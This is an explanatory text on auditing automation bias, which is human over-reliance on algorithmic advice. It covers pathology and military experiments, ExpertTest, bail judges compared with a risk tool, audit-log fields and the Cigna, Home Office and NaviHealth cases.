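Laboratory experiments that ask for a first answer before showing the advice also supply the right answer, which is usually missing at work. The researcher can therefore count how often participants abandon a right answer for wrong advice:

rate of abandonment = right answers abandoned for wrong advice ÷ cases with a right first answer and wrong advice.

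The denominator includes only cases in which the person first answered correctly and the advice was wrong. If the advice contradicts 80 of someone's correct answers and they give up 20 of them, the rate is 25%, however many other cases the experiment included.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with predictions from an AI system. Direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it was on the correct side of that threshold.

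In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert switched sides in line with the AI's prediction. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. The researchers divide 38 by 560 to report an automation bias rate of 7%, but the 560 include cases in which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. Among cases in which an expert started with a right answer and received a wrong prediction, the rate would be 25% if there were 150 such cases and 13% if there were 300.

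The AI still improved the experts' estimates on average. Without time pressure, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. A tool can therefore make estimates more accurate overall while moving more of them to the wrong side of a decision threshold than to the right side. An auditor should check accuracy at that threshold as well as on average.

Half of the estimates had a ten-second countdown. Experts abandoned a right answer 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but their average error in those cases was 28 points with it and 19 without. An auditor can't learn much about time pressure from so few cases, though the experts did give the AI's prediction more weight when they had to hurry.

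The two-week gap kept experts from repeating their first answers, but it may have inflated the count of changed answers. An expert might estimate 27% for an image one week and 23% two weeks later without any advice. A comparison group that repeats the task without the AI would show how many of the 38 changes would have happened anyway.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, avoided that problem by asking for both answers within minutes. They compared 236 cadets from West Point, the US Army's military academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were of similar age and also had some university education. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or the enemy's. They then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random. After seeing it, they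 could change their answer. Some were told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and others that testing was still under way.

The researchers measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which the picture contained enough information to check the advice. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9% of 1,592 trials. That is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the 9% probably has the same kind of broad denominator as the pathologists' 7%.

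Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public. The paper gives two sets of figures for how often people changed their answers after any advice (14% for cadets against 23% for the public, and 6.5% against 11.6%), but in both, cadets changed theirs roughly 40% less often. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5%) as when it hadn't (4.6%), while the public's rate hardly differed. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to either group.

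The researchers suggest that military training and knowledge of AI may explain the difference. But the cadets were also much better at the task, identifying 77% of aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public and the 50% expected from guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to stick with their first answer, and can reasonably take advice from anyone who might know better. The public was also surveyed in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. An auditor who compares two offices should measure how well each does the job unaided before calling one of them deferential.

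An experimenter can also give different advice to different people and compare their decisions. In a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair algorithm or one that discriminated. They were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. But professionals who read every file carefully could still miss it, because each rejected applicant may have some weakness that seems to justify the decision. Detecting it often requires looking at the pattern across many cases.

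Agencies can use the same method in ordinary work. Allegheny's screeners see the score only after entering the information about the call, so the software could ask for a provisional decision just before showing the score. Doing this for a random sample of calls would limit the extra work. The auditor could then find the cases where screeners changed their decision and ask reviewers who haven't seen the score which decision was better.

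Staff who have to record a decision before seeing the score may be more willing to defend it than staff who see the score first, so the results may understate how much staff defer to the score in everyday work. Staff may also enter any provisional decision just to get to the score. If most provisional decisions take two seconds, the auditor shouldn't treat them as judgments.

### Planting wrong advice in live work

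Most recommendations from a good tool are right, so an auditor may have to wait a long time for enough errors to occur naturally. The auditor can instead insert seeded errors, which are deliberately wrong recommendations, to see whether staff reject them.

Airport security has a similar practice called threat image projection. The software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener marks the bag as suspicious, the software reveals that the threat was fictitious. If not, it reports a miss. Airports can thus measure how often each screener detects a threat, which they couldn't do with real bombs because these are so rare. Unlike a seeded error, the practice doesn't test whether people notice a threat after a tool has indicated that there is none.

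To test a hotline, an auditor could have the software recommend "screen out" for a credible report that small children are alone at night. Experienced reviewers should agree beforehand that the information available to the screener contradicts the recommendation. If the error isn't visible in the call or the records, missing it isn't evidence of deference. The auditor should plant some scores that are too high and some that are too low, since Allegheny's screeners were much better at catching the low ones.

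The share of seeded errors that staff reject means little unless the auditor compares it with the override rate for other recommendations. If staff reject 30 of 40 seeded errors but also 70% of ordinary recommendations, rejecting at random at that same rate would have caught about 28 of the 40. The auditor also needs to decide how many errors to seed, since a handful gives only a rough estimate.

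The main objection to seeding errors in the advice is that they could hurt someone. De-Arteaga and colleagues say a randomised field trial of wrong scores on a child-abuse hotline would not be ethically feasible. A falsely low score could leave a child in danger, and a falsely high one could send investigators to a family for no reason.

Airports avoid most of the harm by revealing the fictitious threat before anyone acts on it. A hotline could do the same if its software revealed the error as soon as the screener submitted a decision, displayed the real recommendation and asked her to decide again. This works only if nobody acts on the first decision before the correction. It would be too dangerous for urgent calls, where even a short delay matters, and the software would need a backup in case it failed to reveal the error. The method also suits courts poorly, because a Kentucky judge deciding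 bail in a few minutes over the phone would be acting on false information about a real defendant, who could fairly object even if the officer corrected it at once.

Seeded errors can also reduce trust in good advice, since a screener who has caught several may start to doubt a correct high score. The agency can limit this by telling staff in advance that it will seed errors and by revealing each one promptly, so that staff don't blame the model. But staff who expect errors will probably look harder for them, so their catch rate may be higher than on an ordinary day.

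A safer option is to have screeners decide closed cases again with altered scores. No family is at risk, reviewers can choose cases with clear facts, and every screener can work on the same ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues caution that staff may behave differently with hypothetical calls than with a real allegation of abuse, so a good result shows only that staff are able to catch errors. A bad result is more informative, because staff who follow plainly wrong advice when they know they are being tested are unlikely to do better in a busy week.

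## Testing whether human judgment still adds information

Wrong advice, whether planted or accidental, shows what staff do when the tool fails. Without such cases, an auditor can still learn from ordinary records that include how each case turned out, by testing whether a person's decision helps predict the outcome after controlling for everything the tool knew. A screener who copies the tool adds nothing to the prediction, because her decision follows from its advice. If her decisions do improve the prediction, she must be using information the tool lacks, such as hesitation in the caller's voice.

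It is tempting to compare error rates instead, but a person can be less accurate than the tool and still know something it doesn't. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, show this with a simple model:

outcome = X + U + chance

The tool measures X precisely but has no access to U. The person sees both but notices only whether each is high or low, and their judgment varies from day to day. The tool can easily predict better than the person under these conditions, even though only the person's judgment reflects U.

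### How ExpertTest works

Alur and colleagues call their test ExpertTest. It starts from the null hypothesis that the person adds nothing:

H₀: Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

Here Y is the outcome, Ŷ is the person's decision treated as a prediction, and X is the information available to the tool. The formula means that among cases with the same X, the decision and the outcome are unrelated. It can hold even when people constantly disagree with the tool. Alur and colleagues cite a study finding that judges in Louisiana gave juveniles longer sentences after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. Such sentences depart from any guideline, but the loss provides no information about the defendant.

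To test the hypothesis, the auditor picks pairs of cases with identical or nearly identical X. If the null hypothesis is true, it makes no difference which of the two cases got which decision. The auditor therefore makes perhaps 1,000 copies of the data and, in each copy, tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its two decisions, leaving the outcomes unchanged. The auditor then counts the wrong decisions in each copy. The p-value is roughly the share of copies with fewer errors than the real record, plus half the share with the same number. A small p-value means that chance would rarely have matched decisions to outcomes as well as the staff did.

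Suppose an auditor finds 20 pairs of patients with identical records. In 14 pairs, swapping the two patients' decisions changes nothing, because the doctors made the same decision for both patients or both patients had the same outcome. In each of the other six, the doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two needed hospital care. The doctors admitted the right patient in five of these pairs and the wrong one in the sixth. Tossing a coin for each of the six pairs to decide whether to swap the decisions gives 64 equally likely arrangements. One has no errors, and six have exactly one, like the real record. Counting each of these six ties as half, the p-value is (1 + 6 ÷ 2) ÷ 64 ≈ 6%. The doctors probably know something that isn't in the records, but the p-value is just above the conventional 5% level.

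Using more pairs makes the test more sensitive, but the auditor soon runs out of identical cases and has to pair ones that differ slightly. The doctors may have treated two such patients differently because of a recorded difference, and the auditor can mistake this for evidence of private knowledge.

The auditor also has to choose what X includes. If X is only the tool's score, staff can pass the test by making better use of facts the tool also had. If X is the full set of inputs, they can pass only by using information the tool did not have. Passing either version is evidence against pure deference, because a person who always follows the score would treat two cases with the same score alike.

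### Physicians and a bleeding score

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with bleeding in the digestive tract who came to the emergency departments of three US hospitals between 2014 and 2018. Doctors can assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin, into a number from 0 to 23. Guidelines suggest that patients with a score of 0 or 1 can safely go home. The score leaves out some things a doctor would ask about, including whether the patient takes blood thinners.

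The researchers treated a decision to admit as a prediction that the patient would have a bad outcome. The bad outcomes were urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, and a return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% of patients had a bad outcome.

| Rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
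| Physicians' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

Admitting everyone with a score above 1 was more accurate than the physicians' decisions and missed hardly any more patients in danger. Even so, the physicians evidently had information that no model built on the nine facts could have learned. When the researchers paired patients on those facts, they found 70 pairs in which swapping the decisions would change the number of errors, and physicians had admitted the right patient in 66 of them (p < 0.001).

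The result depends on only 70 of the 1,808 pairs, because physicians admitted nearly everyone. When the test used only the 100 closest pairs, the count was five right and one wrong, as in the example above, and the p-value was 0.061. The test also pools all the physicians, so a skilled minority could have produced the result while their colleagues added no information.

Another worry is that a discharge counts as correct when the patient recovers, even if she missed a treatment she would have received in hospital. Alur and colleagues think this problem is small, because a specialist rather than the emergency physician decides on the treatment and the records show which patients came back.

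ExpertTest becomes impractical when the tool reads images or hundreds of data fields, since no two cases are then nearly identical. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, replace the pairs with groups of cases that look alike to every model in a chosen class. Formally, a set S of cases qualifies if

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

for every model f in the class, where α is a small number. In other words, no model's predictions are more than weakly related to the outcome within the group. If the experts' judgments are still related to it there, the experts add something those models can't. On a task of spotting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, the radiologists did no better than the algorithms on average, but their judgment could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients.

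### When the outcomes are missing

The hospital records covered patients who went home as well as those who stayed. Court records lack the outcomes of defendants judges detained, so nobody can directly evaluate the decision to detain them.

Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 120 of them (15%) miss court or get arrested again. Suppose the tool would also release 800, including 720 of the same people, 100 of whom misbehaved. The judge detained the other 80 people on the tool's list. The tool's misconduct rate would be 12.5% if none of those 80 would have misbehaved, and 22.5% if all of them would have. Her records alone are therefore not enough to tell whether she does better or worse than the tool.

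Filling in detained defendants' missing outcomes with those of released defendants who have the same score doesn't solve the problem. The judge may have detained some defendants because she noticed signs that they were riskier than their scores suggest. Filling in their outcomes this way would then make the tool look better than it is and her judgment look worse than it is.

### Judges compared with the algorithm

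In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool scored each defendant's risk from 1 to 6 and recommended detention for the highest score, which covered about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations.

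A judge may override the tool because she wants to release more people, even if she agrees with it about who is riskiest. The researchers therefore compare each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 90% of defendants, they estimate what the misconduct rate would have been if the tool had released the 90% with the lowest scores. A judge who differs from the tool only in leniency will have the same misconduct rate as the tool. Her rate will be lower if she is better than the tool at ranking defendants by risk, and higher if she is worse.

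The comparison still needs the misconduct rate of everyone the tool would have released, including people the judge detained. The researchers used the court's rota to estimate it. Judges covered shifts around the clock, so which judge a defendant faced within a given shift was close to random, and different judges saw similar defendants. If some judges release nearly all defendants below a given score, the misconduct rate among those they release approximates the rate for everyone below that score.

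Suppose three judges see similar low-scoring defendants. The first releases 80% of them, and 11% of those released commit misconduct. The second releases 90%, with 12% committing misconduct, and the third releases 95%, with 12.5%. The misconduct rate rises by 0.1 percentage points for each additional percentage point of defendants released, so extending the line to 100% gives an estimated misconduct rate of 13% if the whole group were released. The researchers did this with all 62 judges and repeated it for a range of score cut-offs to estimate the tool's misconduct rate at each release rate. For all defendants, the estimate was 14.7%.

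The judges increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points compared with the tool at the same release rate. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% did worse than a lottery releasing the same share of defendants. The 90% and 10% figures are the same in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

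The 69% estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all. The estimates for individual judges were too noisy for the researchers to say reliably who belonged to which group. But the differences between judges were not just luck, because those who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second.

The method depends on the line being a good guide to the defendants whom few judges release. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for the judges beyond that point, at least 87% still did worse than the tool. The method also depends on judges pursuing the goal that the researchers measured. The law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and weighting offences by their cost to society gave almost the same result (91%). In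 other settings, an auditor can't assume that decision-makers are pursuing the measured goal. For example, a hotline screener may be right to send an investigator to a family that needs help, even if the child never enters foster care and the decision therefore counts as a poor prediction.

### Poor overrides and the case for following the tool

The high- and low-performing judges overrode the tool about equally often and for defendants with similar records. To find out how they differed, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts the tool had. Each model reproduced the group's general habits but left out anything else that affected individual decisions. The high-performing judges did better than their model, so the influences it left out were useful information, while the low-performing judges did worse than theirs, so the other influences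 on them were mostly noise.

For example, the weaker judges detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, they also gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money.

An agency could reasonably respond by telling most of its judges to follow the tool. Angelova and colleagues estimate that releasing the same number of people, but choosing them by the tool's ranking, would prevent about 300 offences a year. The results would then justify agreeing with the tool, but a judge who stopped reading the file because she had learned that her overrides do harm would still be deferring to it.

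The poor overrides are evidence against deference, since these judges were plainly using their freedom to disagree with the tool. An auditor should report separately whether people depart from the tool and whether their departures help, because the remedies differ. Requiring all judges to follow the tool would also lose the knowledge of the 10% who outperform it.

### When the decision changes the outcome

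A decision may also change the outcome it is supposed to predict. For example, an officer may sense that one of two parolees with the same record is likely to reoffend and order closer supervision, which prevents the offence. ExpertTest would count that decision as a mistake, because the predicted offence never happened. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not allow for this.

In such cases an auditor has to measure what the overrides achieved. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) tried this for parole in Georgia. Each risk score there, from 1 to 10, comes with a recommended level of supervision, which is standard for scores up to 5, high for 6 to 8 and specialised for 9 and 10. Among 8,352 people with scores next to a threshold, officers followed the recommendation for 74%, raised the level for 15% and lowered it for 11%.

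People whom officers supervised more closely than recommended were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to be arrested again within three years than people for whom officers followed the recommendation. Lowering the supervision level had no detectable effect on rearrest. The estimate with the most controls was a drop of 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of about 2 points either way. Assamidanov and Powell conclude that officers can spot people who benefit from more supervision and can safely spend less time on others.

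The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Assamidanov and Powell stress that parolees were assigned to officers at random, but their main estimates compare people whose supervision level the officers chose to change with people whose level they left alone. They argue that officers raise the level for riskier people, which would hide some of the benefit. The people with raised levels did look riskier in some respects, with more arrests for violence. But they were also older and had fewer arrests for drugs, property offences and felonies overall, and such people generally reoffend less whatever their supervision. Powell also works for the Georgia department that supervises the parolees.

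Even a real drop in reoffending would not prove that officers chose well, because closer supervision might have helped parolees picked at random too. To show good judgment, the auditor would have to find that supervision helped the people the officers chose more than it would have helped others with the same score. The result for lowered levels is also ambiguous, since officers may have recognised who needed less attention, or the level of supervision may hardly matter near the thresholds.

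*Risk Assessment Overrides: Shuffling the Risk Deck Without Any Improvements in Prediction* examines overrides in correctional supervision. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because an override that prevents an offence makes the officer's prediction look worse.

### Separating two kinds of loss

A test of whether people add information doesn't show how much they lose by using it badly. They may follow the tool too often or too seldom, or they may follow it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* separates the two for cases in which the person's own judgment and the tool's advice differ. It uses four quantities:

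- R₀ is the result of always following whichever of the two is better on average.
- R is the best result anyone could achieve by choosing between them case by case.
- Rₘ is the best result for someone who must follow the tool as often as the staff do, but may choose the cases.
- B is the result the staff achieve.

The possible gain from judgment is R − R₀, and the two losses are shares of it:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀)

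discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

Suppose staff and tool disagree in 100 yes-or-no cases. In 60 of them the file is routine, and the tool is right 90% of the time. In the other 40 the file contains something the tool can't read, and the tool is right only 20% of the time. Always following the tool gives 54 + 8 = 62 right decisions (R₀). Following the tool in the routine cases and staff in the other 40 gives 54 + 32 = 86 (R).

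The staff follow the tool in 70 cases, which is 10 too many. At that rate, they would do best by following it in all 60 routine cases and 10 of the others, which would give 54 + 2 + 24 = 80 correct decisions. They actually follow it in 50 routine cases and 20 of the others, and get 45 + 1 + 4 + 16 = 66 right. The reliance loss is 6 ÷ 24 = 25%, and the discrimination loss is 14 ÷ 24 = 58%. Persuading these staff to override more often would therefore recover at most 6 correct decisions, while helping them notice which files the tool can't read would recover up to 14.

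The framework changes the interpretation of some well-known experiments. In one that used questions from a law-school admission test, participants followed the AI too often, and the original researchers suspected that this was why explaining its advice didn't help. The reanalysis found that following it too often lowered participants' performance very little, and that most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their judgment. An office whose algorithm is that much better than its staff can't gain much from their discretion, however careful they are.

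The same research group has since developed a measure that applies more directly to an audit. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, define the value that one source of information adds to another. For human decisions H and a tool's predictions A, it is

value added by people = R(A and H) − R(A),

where R is now the result an ideal decision-maker would achieve with that information. To estimate it, the auditor trains one model to predict outcomes from the tool's predictions alone and another from the predictions and the staff's decisions. The auditor then checks on fresh cases how much better the decisions based on the second model are. ExpertTest indicates whether people add anything, while this measure puts a size on it, such as 12 fewer errors per 1,000 cases. It describes what an ideal user could extract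 from the staff's decisions, so an office may have a high value and still make poor final decisions.

Both measures need care when staff have already seen the advice. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) sets out conditions under which a person and an algorithm together beat either alone. It assumes that neither has seen the other's output, and acknowledges that many real deployments break this assumption. A person who has seen the advice may have dropped a correct view of her own because of it. Her final decision then adds nothing to the tool's, although her original view would have.

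### Offices where hardly anyone overrides

All these methods depend on disagreement, so they have the least usable data where an auditor most suspects deference. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 pairs of identical cases, all with the same recommendation, and 15% of cases end badly. A pair is useful only if both the decisions and the outcomes differ. If overrides are spread evenly, the number of useful pairs falls quickly as the override rate falls.

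| Override rate | Pairs with different decisions | Useful pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 320 | about 82 |
| 5% | 95 | about 24 |
| 1% | 20 | about 5 |
| 0.2% | 4 | about 1 |

If staff pick the right case in 80% of useful pairs, ExpertTest would detect their skill at the 5% level about nine times in ten given 24 such pairs. With five pairs, it would detect their skill only if they were right in every one, which happens one time in three. An auditor who got a null result from so few pairs would not know whether staff had stopped using their own judgment or had rarely had reason to disagree with the algorithm.

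Missing outcomes make the problem worse. If judges follow every recommendation to detain, no defendant with a high score is released, so there are no outcomes to extrapolate from. The court then can't find out whether the tool is right about those defendants or whether following it was a mistake.

Judgments that staff record before seeing the advice can restore some of the lost statistical power, because they vary even when final decisions don't. When a first judgment matches the advice, it can't show whether staff rely on the tool, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. The auditor can run ExpertTest twice on the same cases, once with the first judgments and once with the final decisions. If the first judgments contain information that the tool lacks and the final decisions don't, staff knew something useful and stopped using it after seeing the advice.

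## Reading the audit trail

Even in an office where hardly anyone overrides the tool, the software may have recorded how each case was handled, including when the advice appeared, which documents the person opened and when they clicked "approve." This time-stamped record is called an audit trail, or log. It is better for ruling out careful judgment than for confirming it, because a screener who never opened a family's file can't have weighed what was in it, but one who opened it may still have ignored it.

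### What the log should contain

A log that records only the final decision and its date can be used for little more than counting overrides. It needs more fields to provide evidence about human judgment.

| Field | What it can show |
|---|---|
| What the screen displayed, and when | Whether the person saw a score, a label or a preselected answer, and whether it came before they read the file |
| Version of the model and thresholds | Which rules produced the advice, and what another version would have advised |
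| Records opened, with times | Whether the person looked at anything besides the tool's output before deciding |
| Provisional decision | Whether the person changed their mind after seeing the advice |
| Final decision | Whether the person followed the advice |
| Reason given | Whether the person relied on facts of the case or repeated the tool's output |
| Time spent | Whether there was time to read the file |
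| Who approved or changed the decision | Whether a supervisor enforced the advice |

The log should store what the screen displayed, because a score recalculated later may differ. Researchers could study the Allegheny glitch only because they had both the displayed scores and the corrected ones.

The order of events also matters. Suppose the advice appears at 10:02:00, the reviewer decides at 10:02:06 and then opens the case file at 10:04, perhaps to write a letter. Nothing in the file can have affected the decision, but counting opened files would still treat the case as reviewed. Even where the law requires an agency to keep a log, the auditor should check that the log preserves the order of events.

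Staff may read paper files, phone a colleague or work in another program. Before treating a file as unread, the auditor should ask staff how they work and should combine the logs of all the systems they use.

### Files that nobody opens

The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), looked at employers that use software to score job applicants. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, most of these employers believed the tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and chose who went through. But the regulator frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review low-scoring candidates' scores or responses, and concluded that employers were in practice making solely automated decisions.

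The regulator illustrates this with a manager who sees each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. She has been trained to review every score, but she concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. In the ICO's view she has rubber-stamped the red rejections, even though she clicked the button herself. The same tool can therefore be advisory for candidates with high scores and binding for those with low ones.

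An auditor can look for this by calculating the share of files opened at each score. Suppose a manager opens 190 of 200 green files, 150 of 300 amber files and 10 of 500 red files. She has opened 35% of the files overall but only 2% of the red ones. To estimate how many suitable people she missed, the auditor can give 100 of the unread red files, picked at random, to recruiters who don't know the colours. If they would have invited 8 of the 100 to an interview, the manager probably turned away about 40 suitable people among the 490 whose red files she never read, though with so small a sample the number could be anywhere from 20 to 70.

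Leaving a file unread is sometimes reasonable. If a driving job requires a licence and the applicant has none, nobody needs to read the rest. A fit score based on answers about adaptability is a much weaker reason to stop reading.

Some employers have dropped the human step for rejections, so their tools aren't even formally advisory for those decisions. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

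### Reading the time spent on a case

A short review may be enough for an easy case, so average review time is a poor measure of attention. A better test is whether reviewers take longer on difficult cases, and longer still when the file contradicts the advice.

The auditor needs a measure of case difficulty that doesn't depend on the reviewer, such as the number of conflicting statements in the file or a rating by experienced colleagues who haven't seen the algorithm's advice. After rating the cases, the same colleagues can look at the advice and mark the cases in which the file contradicts it.

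| Cases | Number | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 2 minutes each | 4 minutes each |
| Hard, file supports the advice | 10 | 7 minutes each | 4 minutes each |
| Hard, file contradicts the advice | 10 | 17 minutes each | 4 minutes each |
| All | 100 | 4 minutes on average | 4 minutes on average |

Reviewer A handles easy cases quickly and slows down when something doesn't fit. Reviewer B spends four minutes on every case, which suggests a routine that doesn't change with the contents of the file. Yet a manager who flagged every review under three minutes would flag 80 of A's cases and none of B's.

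The difference in review times doesn't prove that B defers to the tool more than A does. B may read quickly and well, and A may spend the extra minutes looking for a reason to go along with the tool. The auditor should therefore check what each of them decided in the ten cases where the file contradicted the advice. If A departed from the advice in eight and B in one, the decisions, like the times, suggest that B defers more.

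Comparing time spent on overrides with time spent on agreements is less useful. Where a form requires a written reason for an override, writing it adds minutes after the person has already decided, so overrides look more thoughtful than they were. Timing should stop when the person selects a decision. Medians within each row of the table are safer than averages, because one file left open for 50 minutes over lunch adds half a minute to a reviewer's average over 100 cases.

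### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

Some review times are so short that the difficulty of the case hardly matters. Cigna, a large US health insurer, checks some claims with a program called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis." *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reports that PxDx flags claims for tests or procedures that Cigna doesn't accept for the patient's diagnosis, and that company doctors sign off the denials in batches. The account of the sign-off comes from former employees who spoke anonymously.

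The news organisation ProPublica, citing company documents, reported that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A few of these claims could have been reviewed carefully, but not many, because spending five minutes on each of just 1,200 claims (0.4% of the total) would have used up all of that time.

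Cigna (2023) called the portrayal inaccurate. It described PxDx as software that matches billing codes for relatively low-cost procedures after treatment and speeds up payment to doctors. It said PxDx is neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, the company also denied using PxDx to reject claims without review.

If the documents are right, the doctors can't have read the files for more than a tiny share of these denials, so their approval was no check on the software. The denials may still have been correct, because a mismatch between codes can be a sound reason to refuse payment. But a mismatch may also mean only that someone entered the wrong diagnosis, and Cigna notes that doctors can resubmit a denied claim with an updated code. The number of appeals wouldn't settle whether the denials were correct, because former employees allege that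 many patients pay the bill to avoid the trouble of appealing. To find out, an auditor would have to draw a random sample of denied claims and read the files.

Batches can also make a log misleading. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting 50 denials took 10 seconds, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. If the software records the time for the whole batch against every claim, each denial will appear to have taken 10 seconds instead of an average of 0.2 seconds. The log should therefore mark which decisions a person submitted together in one click.

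### When departing takes more work than agreeing

The auditor can also use logs and forms to measure how much work it takes to disagree with the tool. This means going through both paths on the screen and counting the clicks, text boxes, approvals and minutes. Suppose following the tool takes a few seconds and departing from it takes six minutes, because the reviewer must write a reason and wait for a supervisor, as Allegheny's screeners had to for some reports. A reviewer who departs from the tool in 10 of the day's 60 cases spends an hour doing so, and may have less time to read files.

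An agency with an accurate tool may have good grounds for requiring a reason only when staff override it, since many overrides will be mistakes. But the requirement then causes some of the agreement. To measure how much, the agency can take a random share of cases and require a reason for both agreeing and overriding, or for neither. If the override rate is 4% with the usual form and 9% with equal burdens, the usual form was preventing about 5 overrides in every 100 cases.

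The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool has this kind of imbalance. It applies fixed rules to immigration records and recommends the next enforcement step, such as preparing someone's removal from the country. A caseworker accepts or rejects each recommendation. Privacy International, a campaign group that complained about the tool to the ICO in August 2025, relies on manuals and other documents that the Home Office released after freedom-of-information requests.

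According to Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), staff must enter an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. Under several sets of rules, including those for removals, staff also have less time to change an acceptance, which leads towards enforcement, than a rejection.

The Home Office's account appears in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling on one of the requests for documents. The department told the regulator that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones and checks a random sample of data every year. It also said that accepting a recommendation doesn't start the recommended action, because staff must still enter it in the main casework system. The ICO accepted that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool, but it was ruling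 on whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents and did not test how caseworkers behave.

A department can tell staff to reject recommendations freely and still give them a form that makes rejecting slower. Accepting could even take longer overall because of the extra entry in the casework system, so comparing the two requires logs from both that system and the one with the form.

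The Home Office's evaluation of its pilot, cited by Privacy International, found a higher acceptance rate than under the previous way of working. This could mean better recommendations or more deference. The evaluation also found that staff chose "not listed" disproportionately often as their reason for rejecting, and recommended changing the list. The list may have lacked the real reasons, or "not listed" may have been the quickest way to complete the form. The time between opening the list and choosing a reason would help distinguish these explanations.

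Privacy International infers from the Home Office's data-protection assessment that IPIC keeps each recommendation for at least five years but deletes the other personal data. If so, an auditor could count how many recommendations staff accepted but would have to rebuild the facts of each case from other systems, which staff may have updated since.

A form can also leave out an option. Another Home Office tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, recommended whether a person on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag or switch to a handheld tracker. According to Privacy International, it never recommended ending the tracking, and the review forms it generated had no ready-made text for doing so. In about three months of 2023, the Home Office carried out 1,768 reviews and ended tracking in about 16 of them (0.9%). Reviewers may have thought tracking justified in nearly all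 the others, but an audit that compared their decisions only with the tool's two recommendations would not have tested whether the missing option influenced them.

The second check on these decisions was also lopsided. Privacy International infers from the training materials that quality checkers could send back a decision to move someone to the handheld device, but could only give feedback on a decision to keep the ankle tag. The Home Office says it stopped using the tool in August 2023. Privacy International doubts this because a May 2024 letter mentions an automated recommendation in an individual case.

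### Staff held to the prediction

A performance target can discourage staff from overriding an algorithm more than any form they must fill out to do so. NaviHealth, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, manages nursing-home care for health plans and has a program, nH Predict, that estimates how many days a patient will need. A spokesperson told KFF Health News that the predictions "are estimates only" and play no part in coverage decisions.

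In 2022 NaviHealth told case managers to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the days the program projected, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to 1%, according to an Ars Technica report on internal documents that the health-news site STAT obtained. One former case manager said the company fired her for missing the target and for falling behind on paperwork. STAT's entry for the Online Journalism Awards describes the 1% as an overall target, so individual patients could presumably stay longer if others left sooner. Across 50 patients with a predicted stay of 16.6 days each, 1% is about 8 days, so a manager who secured nine more days for one patient would miss the target unless other patients went home early.

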